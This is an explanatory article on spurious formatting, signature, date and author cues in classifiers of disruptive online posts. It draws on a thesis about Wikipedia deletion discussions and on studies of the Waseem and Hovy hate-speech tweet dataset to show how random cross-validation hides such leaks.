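# Spurious formatting and author cues in classifiers of disruptive online posts

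## What is a spurious cue in a classifier of disruptive posts?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing. Forums and social networks use classifiers to find posts that harass, insult or otherwise derail a discussion, and researchers use them to study which words are associated with such behaviour. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, a method called supervised learning. People or an automatic rule first label many posts as, for example, disruptive or constructive. An algorithm then estimates how strongly each feature of the text is associated with each label, and the classifier uses those estimates to label other posts.

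This procedure does not restrict the algorithm to features related to disruption. If many of the disruptive posts come from one person who signs every post the same way, the signature will predict the label well. The signature is then a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of what the label is meant to capture.

### From labelled posts to feature weights

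The simplest classifiers treat a post as a bag of words, counting each word and ignoring the order. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe the textbook case, naive Bayes, whose training is mostly counting. For each word, the algorithm calculates the word's share of all the words in disruptive posts and its share of all the words in constructive posts. It first adds one to every count (add-one smoothing), because the method multiplies these shares together and a single zero would make the product zero regardless of the other words.

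In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum, and a post's score is

ln [P(disruptive) / P(constructive)] + the sum, over its words, of ln [P(word | disruptive) / P(word | constructive)].

If the score is above zero, the program labels the post disruptive. Each word adds a number to the score, called its feature weight. A positive weight pushes the post towards "disruptive" and a negative one towards "constructive". The arithmetic is the same whether the "word" is an English verb, a piece of a web address or part of a nickname.

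Logistic regression and linear support vector machines (SVMs) also give each term one weight, but they fit all the weights together, so a term's weight depends on which other terms are in the model. These weights can be odd too. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression on film reviews and found that "seagal", the surname of a martial-arts actor, had a larger weight for the negative class than "failure".

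Many systems rescale term counts before training using tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). The usual version multiplies a term's count in a post by the logarithm of (all posts ÷ posts containing the term), so a word that appears in nearly every post gets almost no weight. Ruster (2016), in *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, a thesis on Wikipedia's discussions about deleting articles, used it to reduce the weight of common words such as conjunctions. But tf-idf ignores the labels, and it doesn't protect against a signature, which is rare in the data as a whole but appears in nearly everything its owner writes.

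### Which associations are spurious?

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define an attribute and a label as spuriously correlated when the probability of the label given the attribute differs from the label's overall probability. This is easy to compute, but it holds for any informative word, including insults, so someone still has to judge how the word relates to the label. Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label, and they have human annotators decide. Two annotators agreed on 96% of terms, and most disagreements involved slang and abbreviations.

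Annotators agreed less on a harder version of the exercise. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) had two annotators mark which of the 200 tokens most associated with hate speech across four platforms were potentially hateful and which related to a minority identity. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69 before the annotators discussed their differences and 0.83 after. Some of the difficulty came from word fragments, which can be hard to interpret.

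Three kinds of spurious cue come up again and again in this field:

- *Formatting residue* is text that software or markup left behind and that survived cleaning, such as an HTML tag, a timestamp or the "RT" that marks a retweet.
- *Author cues* reveal who wrote a post. A username or signature does this openly, and a pet phrase or a favourite topic does it less openly.
- *Identity terms* are words that name social groups, such as "Muslim" or "gay". Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which widely used toxicity classifiers flagged harmless sentences merely because they mentioned women, blind people or gay people.

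Identity terms concern the people a post is about, while author cues concern the person who posted it, and the two need different tests and repairs. Residue and author cues are harder to separate. A signature left in the training data by failed cleaning is residue, but it is also an author cue because it points to a person. Even "utc", the time-zone abbreviation in ordinary Wikipedia signatures, can help to identify someone if the cleaning step missed only a few people's signatures, as Ruster suspected had happened in the Wikipedia data. Topic words can also be hard to classify. For example, "football" predicts hate speech in a well-known set of tweets published by Waseem and Hovy only because of how the set was put together.

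### One signature and one swear word

An invented dataset contains 100 disruptive and 100 constructive posts. One editor's signature appears in 30 of the disruptive posts and 2 of the constructive ones. A swear word appears in 8 disruptive posts and no constructive ones. Neither appears more than once in a post, and the two classes contain the same total number of words, so the denominators cancel.

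| Feature | Disruptive posts | Constructive posts | Log ratio with add-one smoothing | PMI with the disruptive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 30 | 2 | ln(31/3) = 2.34 | ln 1.875 = 0.63 |
| Swear word | 8 | 0 | ln(9/1) = 2.20 | ln 2 = 0.69 |

The fourth column shows the naive Bayes weight. By this measure, the signature is a stronger sign of disruption than the swear word. Its presence multiplies the odds that a post is disruptive by about ten, compared with nine for the swear word.

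The last column ranks them in the opposite order. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were independent. In an example from the lecture notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), "grape" occurs in 20 of 1,000 word pairs, "wine" in 50 and the two together in 8, which is eight times as often as expected by chance. Ramponi and Tonelli apply the same formula to a token and a class. Here, the signature and the disruptive label occur together in 30 of 200 posts, or 0.15. If they were independent, the proportion would be 32/200 × 100/200 = 0.08, so the ratio is 0.15/0.08 = 1.875. For the swear word, the ratio is 0.04/0.02 = 2.

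The ranking reverses because, with classes of fixed size, PMI depends only on what fraction of the posts containing a feature are disruptive (30 out of 32 for the signature, 8 out of 8 for the swear word), not on how often the feature occurs. In a balanced dataset the maximum PMI is ln 2, and a typo that occurs once, in a disruptive post, reaches it just as the swear word does. Smoothing tends to work against rare words, since adding 1 to a count of zero lowers a rare word's score a lot. The ranking in the fourth column is rather fragile, because the swear word moves back to the top if the amount added to the counts is less than 0.8 instead of 1.

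The choice of statistic, and even of a smoothing constant, therefore determines which term an inspector sees first. The signature tops the list of weights, but an inspector who reads the PMI list will see a swear word first and may well conclude that nothing is wrong. Something similar happens in real classifiers. In one of Ruster's SVMs, the term with the highest weight for disruption was "keep", a routine recommendation in deletion debates that appeared in 22.75% of disruptive posts and 19.90% of constructive ones. The top-ranked swear word came 17th, even though it was about fifteen times as common in disruptive posts as in constructive ones (0.77% against 0.05%).

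The two columns also differ in that a PMI table needs no trained model, so a high value shows only that a cue is available in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava make this point about "never", whose presence nearly triples the odds of the label "contradiction" in a standard collection of sentence pairs. That figure alone does not show whether a neural network trained on the collection relies on the word.

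### How good does the signature look?

Suppose a program flags exactly the posts that contain the signature. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are disruptive, is 30/32, or 94%. Its recall, the share of disruptive posts that it flags, is 30%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, stays close to the lower value, at 0.45. A program that flags exactly the posts that contain the swear word has perfect precision, but its recall is 8% and its F1 is 0.15. Judged by F1, the signature is three times as useful as the swear word.

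(Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, gives 64% and 54%. It is usable here because the classes are balanced. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if only 100 tweets in a million are about a given subject, a program that never finds any of them is 99.99% accurate.)

Suppose we now leave this editor's posts out of training, that nobody else uses the signature, and that other people wrote the eight posts with the swear word. That leaves 70 disruptive and 98 constructive posts to learn from, none of which contain the signature. The standard practice is to ignore a word that never occurred in training, so the signature gets no weight. The editor's 32 posts don't contain the swear word either, so a classifier with only these two features labels them all constructive, because constructive posts are more common in its training data. It misses all 30 disruptive posts, which it would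 have caught when the editor was included in training.

A real classifier could also use other words. Its accuracy on those 32 posts would measure the part of its skill that does not depend on having been trained on this author's posts.

### Why random cross-validation misses the problem

K-fold cross-validation, the usual check on a classifier, would not have caught any of this. The researcher splits the data into k folds, trains the classifier on all but one, and tests it on the one left out. The researcher repeats this until every fold has served as the test set, then averages the scores. Researchers commonly use ten folds and ordinarily assign posts to them at random.

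With ten random folds, about 29 of the editor's 32 posts land in the training data each time. On average, 27 of these are disruptive and 1.8 are constructive, which gives the signature a weight of ln(28/2.8) = 2.30, almost exactly the same as before. The three or so posts in the test fold carry the same signature, and the classifier flags them. Averaged over the folds, precision and recall also barely change. This looks like a successful test on unseen posts, but the training data includes other posts by the same editor.

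For the same reason, Wang and Culotta would not expect accuracy on a random sample to improve when spurious words are removed, and it can easily get worse. Deleting the signature from the invented dataset deprives the classifier of its best feature, so a team that picks models by cross-validation score has an incentive to leave it in.

The problem is an assumption that the samples are independent. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of medical data with several samples per patient and recommends splitting by group, so that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. A tutorial notebook, *cross validation grouping*, describes a close parallel to the signature problem, using handwritten digits with several examples of each digit from each writer. If the samples are shuffled, the same writer's digits appear in both sets, and the model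 learns how each writer forms a digit instead of what the digit looks like in general. For online posts the group is the author, and the corresponding check is an author-disjoint split, in which no author appears in both sets.

This matters more for online discussions than it would if everyone posted equally often. Ruster found that about 11.5% of registered editors had written 90% of the posts in deletion discussions, so under a random split the busiest authors will almost always be on both sides. He also ran into a cruder leak. In one experiment he merged each editor's posts from a single day into overlapping blocks of text, so that a post could appear in several blocks. With random folds the SVM beat chance on every measure, because it was partly being tested on text it had trained on. When he split the data in order instead, it did no better than chance. (The ordered folds were also slightly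 unbalanced between the classes, but he thought the effect of that was small.)

### What goes wrong in practice

For the people whose posts are classified, the worst result is a false accusation. In the invented dataset, the signature rule flags 2 of the 100 constructive posts, a false positive rate of only 2%. But the same editor wrote both, and they are that editor's only constructive posts, so the editor's false positive rate is 100%. In the full naive Bayes model, the other words in a post could outweigh the signature, but each of the editor's posts would start with odds of ten to one that it is disruptive.

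The classifier also does badly wherever the cue is missing. Disruptive newcomers do not have the signature, so the 30 points of recall it supplied don't show how many of them the classifier will catch. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a classifier is moved to another platform. Ramponi and Tonelli listed the tokens most associated with hate speech on each of their four platforms, and the lists differed clearly. The tokens mostly concerned race on the white supremacist forum Stormfront, included more about religion on the social network Gab, and were more varied on Reddit and Twitter. "RT" was third on the Twitter list but dropped out of the top ten when they averaged over all four platforms. A model that relies on "RT" has learned a cue that is useless on a forum without retweets.

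Spurious cues can also mislead researchers who want to learn about language rather than moderate posts. Ruster wanted to know whether constructive posts use "I" more often, as some popular advice on communication suggests. He imagines a very active, constructive editor called Steve who changes his signature to "I am Steve". If the cleaning step misses the signature, "I" may look like a mark of constructive writing, and the study will seem to confirm the advice even though the result came from one editor's signature.

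## Why did signature fragments predict blocks on Wikipedia?

Steve is invented, but Ruster had a real result in mind. In one of his classifiers, two of the ten terms with the most extreme weights were "oct" and "utc", which look like pieces of the date stamp at the end of a Wikipedia signature. That classifier also did much better than the others in his main series. He thought the cleaning step had missed some people's signatures, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise those people.

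Because of how Ruster put the dataset together, most of the posts in one class were written years after the posts in the other. This gap probably accounts for more of the improvement than the signature fragments do, though the fragments were certainly there.

The posts come from Articles for Deletion, Wikipedia's deletion discussions. A discussion usually runs for seven days, after which an administrator decides. Ruster downloaded the site's public data as of June 2015, which contained 326,538 discussion pages, and extracted about 3.47 million posts by registered users. Besides "I", he was interested in "you" and other function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions.

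### Labels taken from the block log

Nobody had labelled these posts, and there were too many to label by hand, so Ruster used Wikipedia's block log, which records when administrators suspend people's right to edit. If an administrator blocked a registered user, he labelled everything that user had posted in deletion discussions during the previous day as disruptive. He labelled all other posts as constructive, including the same user's older ones.

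An entry in the log gives the time, the user, the administrator and a free-text reason, but it doesn't identify a post or even a page. The rule therefore gives all of a person's posts from that day the same label. If someone lost their temper in one discussion and was civil in three others, all four contributions go into the disruptive class, a problem Ruster raises himself. As a result, some disruptive posts come in small batches with the same author and signature, and an author cue is most useful in data like that.

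Many blocks had little to do with language. Ruster first tried keeping only those whose stated reason mentioned something like personal attacks, harassment or vandalism, but that left just 16,548 blocks of registered users. So he started instead from all 821,074 blocks of registered users and removed the clearly irrelevant ones, such as malfunctioning bots, spam, copyright infringement and people who had asked to be blocked to make themselves take a break. That left 800,737, and all his classifiers did better with this larger set. But 109,042 of the blocks of registered users cited sock puppetry, in which one person uses several accounts to pose as different people. A sock puppet's posts can be entirely polite, and one administrator had blocked somebody over legal threats sent by email.

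Users are also commonly blocked for edit warring. *Pushing Your Point of View* (2011), a study of manipulation on Wikipedia, examined a set of blocked users and found that many of the blocks were for breaking the three-revert rule, which limits how often an editor can undo changes to a page within 24 hours. Ruster does not list edit warring among the block reasons he filtered out.

He chose the one-day window by experiment, averaging the accuracy of his three classifiers for each of nine windows from 13 hours to six days. Accuracy was highest at one day (62.96%), slightly lower at 13 hours (62.58%), and declined beyond one day to 58.77% at six days. This is roughly what one would expect if posts further from a block have less to do with it. But choosing labels by how well a classifier can reproduce them is a bit risky, because it favors labels that are easy to predict for any reason, including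 signatures.

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) give some evidence of how many "disruptive" posts really were disruptive. They took five Wikipedia talk-page comments from around each block for personal attacks and had at least ten people judge each comment. A majority saw an attack in 16.9% of these comments, compared with 0.9% of comments chosen at random. Comments near a block were therefore about nineteen times as likely to be attacks, but about five out of six were not attacks.

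The 16.9% figure doesn't carry over directly, because "disruptive" is a broader term than "personal attack" and talk pages are not deletion discussions. But the blocks Ruster used were for almost any reason, which should make his labels noisier if anything. Some attacks will also have ended up in his constructive class, since Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that administrators blocked the author within a week after only about 11% of attacks. These errors matter less, because only about 1% of comments are attacks, so they would make up a tiny part of that class.

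Ruster also asked four people to judge whether each of 30 randomly chosen posts had led to a block within a day. They were right 55% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was only 0.18. He warns against treating this as a serious user study, and with 120 judgments, 55% is only six more correct answers than expected from guessing at random. His best classifier later did better than these people on randomly sampled posts. This doesn't prove that anything was wrong, because a program can pick up faint patterns over thousands of posts that no reader would notice. But when a program that counts words can separate two classes that readers can hardly tell apart, it makes sense to check which words it uses.

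### What the cleaning removed and what it missed

Wikipedia stores every version of a page as a complete text, so Ruster first had to work out who had written each part. He used WikiWho, an algorithm that attributes each word to an editor and reached 95% precision in its developers' own test. He then removed everything the editor had not written as language.

Preprocessing removed HTML tags and styling but kept the text between the tags. It also removed web addresses, because otherwise a link to ddg.gg would add "http", "ddg" and "gg" to the editor's vocabulary. It kept links to Wikipedia's own policy pages but turned each into a single word, so a link to WP:NPA, the policy against personal attacks, became "WPNPA".

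Templates, which are ready-made pieces of text, were harder. When an editor inserts one by reference, the page source contains only the template's name in braces, which is easy to delete. But the editor can also have the software paste in the template's full text, and then it looks like something the editor typed. Checking every post against every past version of every template would have taken too long. Ruster grouped identical posts to see which templates came up most often and wrote patterns to remove those, leaving the rarer ones in. (The problem is bigger on talk pages, where Wulczyn and colleagues found that bots or templates had produced between 20% and 50% of comments.)

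He removed signatures because they can distort the word counts, as Steve's did, and because they identify their authors. In his words, "classifiers should not learn to detect editors".

A default signature has a regular form, with a link to the user's page, another to their talk page, and a time stamp such as "06:07, 26 April 2024 (UTC)". Ruster removed signatures with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text. But under Wikipedia's signatures guideline, registered users can replace the name with a nickname and add colours, symbols and their own HTML, up to 255 characters. A pattern written for the default signature can fail as soon as someone changes part of it. According to the guideline, a script called Unclutter, which replaces other people's signatures with plain ones, can't recognise every signature either. Ruster removed all the regular signatures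 and many of the customised ones.

Customising a signature normally changes the name but not the time stamp. If a pattern for removing signatures fails on a decorated name and leaves the whole signature in, the post keeps both the nickname and the "utc". The "utc" narrows the author down only to the people whose signatures weren't removed.

"Oct" is a little harder to explain. The default time stamp in the current guideline spells out the month, and Ruster's stemmer, which cuts words down to their roots, would shorten "October" to "octob". So "oct" must come from someone who abbreviated the month, or perhaps from an older time-stamp format that his patterns did not cover.

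The signatures that remained in the posts are also likely to be the most common ones. About 12,900 editors (11.5%) wrote 90% of the posts, averaging some 240 each, while the rest averaged between three and four. Ruster argues that very active editors are the most likely to customise their signatures, since they know the markup and probably care more about being recognised. When he checked recent posts by hand, he still found fragments of signatures from highly active editors.

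Markup also survived, partly because people write broken HTML and partly because of attribution errors. If an editor puts a word in italics and WikiWho credits the first angle bracket to someone else, the cleaning program doesn't detect an opening tag. It therefore leaves the closing tag in place too, and the letter "i" enters the post twice. Because Ruster converted everything to lower case and deliberately kept one-letter words, a stray italics tag looks exactly like the pronoun "I", one of the two words he most wanted to study.

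### Results on randomly sampled posts

For the main experiment, Ruster combined all the disruptive posts with an equal number of constructive ones drawn at random from the whole collection. He trained an SVM, a naive Bayes classifier and a classifier based on language models, which learns the typical word sequences of each class and chooses the class whose sequences better match the post. In tenfold cross-validation, the SVM was right 67.73% of the time, naive Bayes 61.60% and the language models 58.45%. Ruster thought reliable conclusions would require scores of about 80%.

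Seven of the SVM's ten most extreme terms were specific to Wikipedia. They included "fancruft" (material that interests only devoted fans), "nom" (as in "delete as per nom", meaning the editor agrees with the nomination) and "redirect". Another was "small", the HTML tag for smaller type. Ruster could not explain why so many HTML tags had survived. They may have come from signatures, which people decorate with HTML, but that is a guess.

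The ranking of "keep" above every swear word is less odd given how much more often "keep" occurs. A rule that flags every post containing "keep" would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 94% for "fuck", the swear word with the highest weight, but very few posts contain "fuck". In a balanced sample, flagging only posts with "keep" gives an overall accuracy of 51.4%, and flagging only those with "fuck" gives 50.4%. Both rules are weak, but "keep" improves on guessing by about four times as much. An SVM does not set its weights by this calculation, and "keep" still seems too weak a clue to rank first, so its weight probably also depends on the words that appear with it.

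Ruster suggests that "keep" might be associated with blocks because people defend articles they wrote themselves and sock puppets turn up to support them. He also read some of the disruptive posts containing "keep" and found that they often contained personal attacks. If sock puppetry is the main reason, "keep" predicts the label well enough but is weak evidence that a post is disruptive, because the administrator was objecting to the extra accounts.

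His clearest finding about language concerned the word "you", which made up 10.64 of every 1,000 words in disruptive posts and 4.52 in constructive ones. "You" and "your" were both among the SVM's five strongest terms for disruption, and when he trained the SVM on function words alone, "you" ranked first by a wide margin. Determining whether "you" reflects quarrelsome writing or is itself a spurious cue requires a different kind of test.

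The word "I" was more common in constructive posts (10.70 per 1,000 words, against 6.40 in disruptive ones), yet it ranked 62nd among the SVM's terms for disruption. Ruster wondered whether a few constructive posts used it many times. Stray italics tags could also have distorted the count.

### Posts that appeared in both training and test data

Single posts gave mediocre results, so Ruster also tried giving the classifiers more context by combining posts into overlapping blocks of text. For example, posts A, B and C from the same day became ABC, BC and C.

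With random folds, which allowed the same text to appear in both training and test data, the SVM reached 86.78% accuracy with an AUC of 0.95, and naive Bayes reached 81.50% accuracy. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen disruptive post higher than a randomly chosen constructive one, so 0.5 is chance.

When Ruster split the data in order, the SVM's accuracy fell by more than 43 points, to 43.18%. That is clearly worse than guessing, so something must have gone wrong in the ordered run, and the drop can't be used to measure the size of the leak.

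The likely cause is the class imbalance that Ruster thought unimportant. He reports that half of the runs had four disruptive posts for every five constructive ones, and the other half the reverse. With ten equal folds and equal classes, each class fills five folds. If the nine training folds are in a ratio of four to five, they lack one fold of one class, so the test fold must have contained only that class. He seems to have trained the SVM on slightly more constructive posts than disruptive ones and tested it only on disruptive ones, then done the opposite. A classifier that always guessed the more common class in its training data would have scored zero. This would also explain why his software returned no AUC for these runs, since an AUC can't be calculated from a single class.

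The language-model classifier is a better test of merging, because Ruster wrote its cross-validation himself and kept the classes balanced in every fold. It got 53.24% on the merged posts, down from 58.45% on single posts and not far from chance. So merging probably didn't help, and most of the SVM's apparent gain over its 67.73% on single posts came from the overlap.

### The jump in accuracy on the oldest discussions

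Ruster repeated his experiments on several new samples and got about the same results, with one exception. All three classifiers improved when he took posts in chronological order, starting from the oldest discussions. The SVM's AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.890, and its "disruptive" labels were correct 87.20% of the time, up from 71.03%.

| Classifier | All words, random sample | All words, oldest discussions | Function words, random sample | Function words, oldest discussions |
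|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 67.73% | 79.12% | 58.34% | 60.27% |
| Naive Bayes | 61.60% | 69.77% | 55.73% | 59.86% |
| Language models | 58.45% | 66.56% | 55.81% | 59.06% |

In this run, the SVM's most extreme terms included "oct", "utc", "per", "you", "delet" (the stem of "delete") and "vaniti" (the stem of "vanity"). Editors used to dismiss self-promoting articles as vanity, until a guideline on conflicts of interest replaced the term.

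With function words alone, the SVM gained only about two points, compared with more than eleven with all features. Whatever made the old sample easier was therefore mostly in its content words and leftover fragments, but several explanations fit this result.

Ruster offers two explanations: words such as "vanity" that occur only in this dataset, and signatures that his patterns had missed. He inspected some posts by hand and concluded that "oct" and "utc" were probably left over from customised signatures.

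He is less clear about whose signatures they were. When discussing the results, he concludes that they belonged to very active editors who contributed constructively. Later, in a chapter on possible errors, he lists "oct" and "utc" among the five strongest terms for *disruptive* posts. Both can be right only if the fragments came from constructive editors and somehow counted against them.

If signatures did matter, they more likely belonged to constructive regulars than to disruptive editors. A 13-hour window contained 10,067 blocks of people who had taken part in deletion discussions, so the one-day window must contain at least as many, which leaves fewer than two disruptive posts per block on average. Some people get blocked repeatedly, but it would be hard for even a handful of signatures to cover much of the disruptive class. The constructive posts in this sample came from a short period,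 and a few regulars may well have written a large share of them.

### Did the classifier learn signatures or dates?

For the old sample, Ruster again used all the available disruptive posts. He then took an equal number of constructive posts in chronological order, starting with the first. So only the constructive half was old, since the disruptive posts came from the whole history of the discussions, up to 2015.

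The captions in the thesis are less clear, since they refer to the chronologically first 19,237 posts, which could mean that both halves were old. But the arithmetic supports the first reading. Ruster reports that constructive posts outnumbered disruptive ones by about 179 to 1 in the full collection of 3,467,402 posts. Dividing by 180 gives roughly 19,260 disruptive posts, which matches 19,237 to within rounding. In other words, 19,237 is the size of the entire disruptive class. (Elsewhere he gives the total as 21,213, but that figure fits the ratio of 162 to 1 that he reports for merged posts.)

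The constructive half probably covered between a few weeks and a few months, a small part of the decade or so that the disruptive posts cover. Discussion pages contained between ten and eleven posts on average, so the 19,237 constructive posts correspond to about 1,800 discussions. According to The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's community newspaper, there were about 28,000 deletion discussions a year on average between 2005 and 2020. At that rate, 1,800 discussions take a little over three weeks. The earliest discussions may have been shorter or less frequent, which would stretch the period to a few months.

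The figures for "vanity" point the same way. Ruster counted 36,830 uses before the word disappeared, nearly twice the number of posts in the constructive half. Unless editors typically wrote it twice in every post, it was still in use when the last of those constructive posts appeared. The constructive posts therefore all come from a time when people said "vanity", while many of the disruptive ones come from years when nobody did. A classifier can gain accuracy from this without learning anything about disruption or about any individual. (Ruster dates the disappearance to 2004, which may be wrong, since The Signpost counts these discussions only from 2005. The argument works whatever the year.)

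This is confounding by date: the age of a post is tied to its label, so anything that reveals the age also predicts the label. Ruster never says that he compared the dates of the two classes, so this explanation is an inference from his description and his numbers. It would explain a result that puzzled him. "Delete" was the strongest sign of a constructive post and "per" the strongest sign of a disruptive one, even though "per" mostly appears in the phrase "delete as per nom". If that phrase became common only after the first few months, "per" would mark a later post, and in this sample later posts were always disruptive.

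"Utc" and "oct" could also reflect when a post was written. If the earliest time stamps had a format that Ruster's patterns missed, "utc" would survive mainly in old posts and mark them as constructive. It would instead survive mainly in newer posts, and mark them as disruptive, if customised signatures became popular later. "Oct" is even easier to explain, because in a sample covering a few weeks it would be unusually common if those weeks fell in October and almost absent otherwise. Since this explanation fits either a positive or a negative weight, the weights of these two terms don't really test it.

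The best evidence against the date explanation is that Ruster couldn't reproduce the improvement. When he took chronological samples from more recent discussions, accuracy fell back to about the level of the random samples. If he built these samples the same way, with constructive posts from a short period and disruptive posts from all years, dates should have helped at least somewhat. The earliest vocabulary may have been unusually distinctive, and later posts may have differed much less from one another. He may also have drawn both classes from the same recent period, in which case dates would not have helped. He does not say which method he used, and he did not have time to try every part of the collection.

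The same result is at least as hard to reconcile with the signature explanation. Ruster also found leftover signatures from very active editors in the newer posts, and a small group of regulars could dominate a few weeks of discussion in any year. If recognising those editors had produced the eleven-point gain, a similar gain should have appeared in the later samples.

Differences in date probably explain most of the improvement, and the signature fragments a part that can't be estimated from these results. Dates are unlikely to explain the finding about "you", because it also appears in the random sample, where the constructive posts come from all years. Author cues are more likely to have affected the 67.73%, because Ruster never divided the data by author.

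A new sample could test whether the SVM relied on dates or on recognising authors. Each disruptive post would be paired with a constructive post from the same week, and the SVM would be trained again on the earliest years. If accuracy dropped from 79% to about 68%, the dates were responsible for the difference. If it stayed near 79%, an author-disjoint split would show how much of the remaining accuracy came from recognising authors. Ruster released his code under an open licence, so it could be reused for this test.

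## Can a classifier learn who wrote a post without seeing the username?

Ruster never separated the authors in his training data from those in his test data, so his results don't show whether his classifiers had learned to recognise editors. When several research groups separated authors this way in a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, scores fell substantially.

Waseem and Hovy, in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither. One account wrote nearly all of the racist tweets, so a classifier can do well on them by learning that account's vocabulary and favourite subjects, without seeing the username.

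### How three accounts came to dominate the data

Abusive tweets are rare, so a random sample would have contained very few. Waseem and Hovy instead searched for 17 terms, including slurs, "gamergate" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, which often prompted sexist tweets about its female contestants. They also picked out a small number of prolific users from the results. According to their paper, nine users wrote the racist tweets and 613 wrote the sexist ones, but it does not report how many tweets each user wrote.

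Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer found in *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019) that a single account had written 1,915, or 99%, of the racist tweets in the dataset they examined. Two accounts had written 1,320 and 948 of the sexist tweets, together more than 70%.

When one person wrote nearly all of the racist tweets, any word that person uses more than others do can get a high weight for racism, even if it has nothing to do with racism. In Waseem and Hovy's logistic regression, which used sequences of up to four characters, the strongest signs of racism were mostly fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim", such as "sla" and "musl". Klubička and Fernández report in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) that most of the racist tweets attack Islam and that a user with an anti-Islam name wrote most of them. The fragments therefore mark both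 a topic and an author, which can't be separated in this data because hardly anyone else wrote a racist tweet.

The account name could even affect the label. Under the last of Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria, an ambiguous tweet on a sensitive topic counted as offensive if it contained an offensive screen name. Their classifier's input also included the text of each user's profile description, which provided more direct information about the author.

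The larger of the two sexist accounts was named "Yes You're Sexist", which sounds more like an account for collecting other people's sexist remarks than for making them. That is a guess from the name, but other details fit. "Sexist" and "#notsexist" were among the ten most common words in the class. Klubička and Fernández found that about 30% of the hateful tweets were retweets, and that the labels did not distinguish endorsing a remark from objecting to it. If the guess is right, this author's "style" is largely a matter of which remarks they selected, and many different people wrote those remarks.

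### Why do papers report different shares?

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) says that two users produced 65% of the hate speech in this dataset, and the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) repeats the figure. The 65% is the share of all hateful tweets, racist and sexist together, that came from the top racist account and the top sexist account. It doesn't contradict the 99% and 70%, which have different denominators. The counts in Klubička and Fernández give 64% for the same two accounts.

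Deleted tweets explain most of the remaining differences. Waseem and Hovy released only the tweets' ID numbers, so each team had to download the text from Twitter and could get only the tweets that were still there. *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) and Chaudhry and Lease's *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) report how much of the dataset was missing when they downloaded it.

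| Source | Tweets | Racist | Sexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, original labels | 16,914 | 1,972 | 3,383 |
| Klubička and Fernández, May 2017 | 16,172 | 1,942 | 3,126 |
| Arango and colleagues, late 2018 | 14,949 | 1,851 | 2,988 |
| *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection*, 2019 | 11,170 | 17 | 2,914 |
| Chaudhry and Lease, 2020 | 10,103 | 6 | 2,777 |

Arango and colleagues even give two figures for the top sexist account, 40% in one place and 44% in another. Its 1,320 tweets are 44% of the sexist tweets that they could still download and 39% of those in the original release, so they may have switched denominators without saying so. (Deletion can't explain everything. They found eight authors of racist tweets, while Klubička and Fernández had found five a year and a half earlier. Perhaps some suspended accounts had come back.)

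The number of tweets labeled racist fell from 1,851 to 17 within about a year, almost certainly because the one account behind them disappeared. Later studies of "the Waseem and Hovy data" are therefore almost entirely about sexism.

### Football, commentators and personal names

Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious of the Waseem and Hovy dataset because a classifier did unexpectedly well on it. They ran the same classifier on six collections of abusive posts and measured macro F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. They expected lower scores where fewer of the abusive posts contained openly abusive words. Only 44.4% of the abusive tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset contained such words, compared with 51.3% of the abusive posts in a collection by Warner and Hirschberg. Yet the classifier scored 80.5% on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and 71.8% on the Warner and Hirschberg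 posts.

Next they ranked words by pointwise mutual information with the abusive class. In a Twitter dataset sampled almost at random, the top ten were all swear words and slurs. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of those tweets complain about women commentating on football, and the dataset contains few harmless tweets about sport to balance them.

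To see whether the classifier reacted to such words, the researchers collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive. At least 325 of the 350 flags were therefore false alarms.

Wiegand and colleagues treat this as topic bias, separate from author bias, but the two may be hard to separate here. None of the 17 search terms concerns sport, so the football tweets probably entered the dataset some other way. The prolific users whom Waseem and Hovy picked out are an obvious possible source. If the tweets came from them, "football" is partly an author cue.

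In another experiment, they deleted 25 topic words from the data and retrained the classifier. Macro F1 fell from 80.49% to 74.72%. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.33%. These are large drops for removing about 0.2% of the vocabulary, but the experiment lacks a control. Deleting 25 equally predictive insults would presumably lower the score too, so the drop alone doesn't show that the words were spurious. The 74.72% may also still partly reflect author recognition, because the folds were not separated by author and the remaining words could identify the main accounts.

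In Kumar and colleagues' dataset of Facebook posts, common Arabic names such as "Azan" and "Nahid" correlated strongly with abuse. It isn't clear whether these people wrote the posts or other users were addressing them. Either way, a classifier that learns the association will be biased against posts that mention someone called Nahid. The names also suggest a religion or ethnic group, so they work partly as identity terms.

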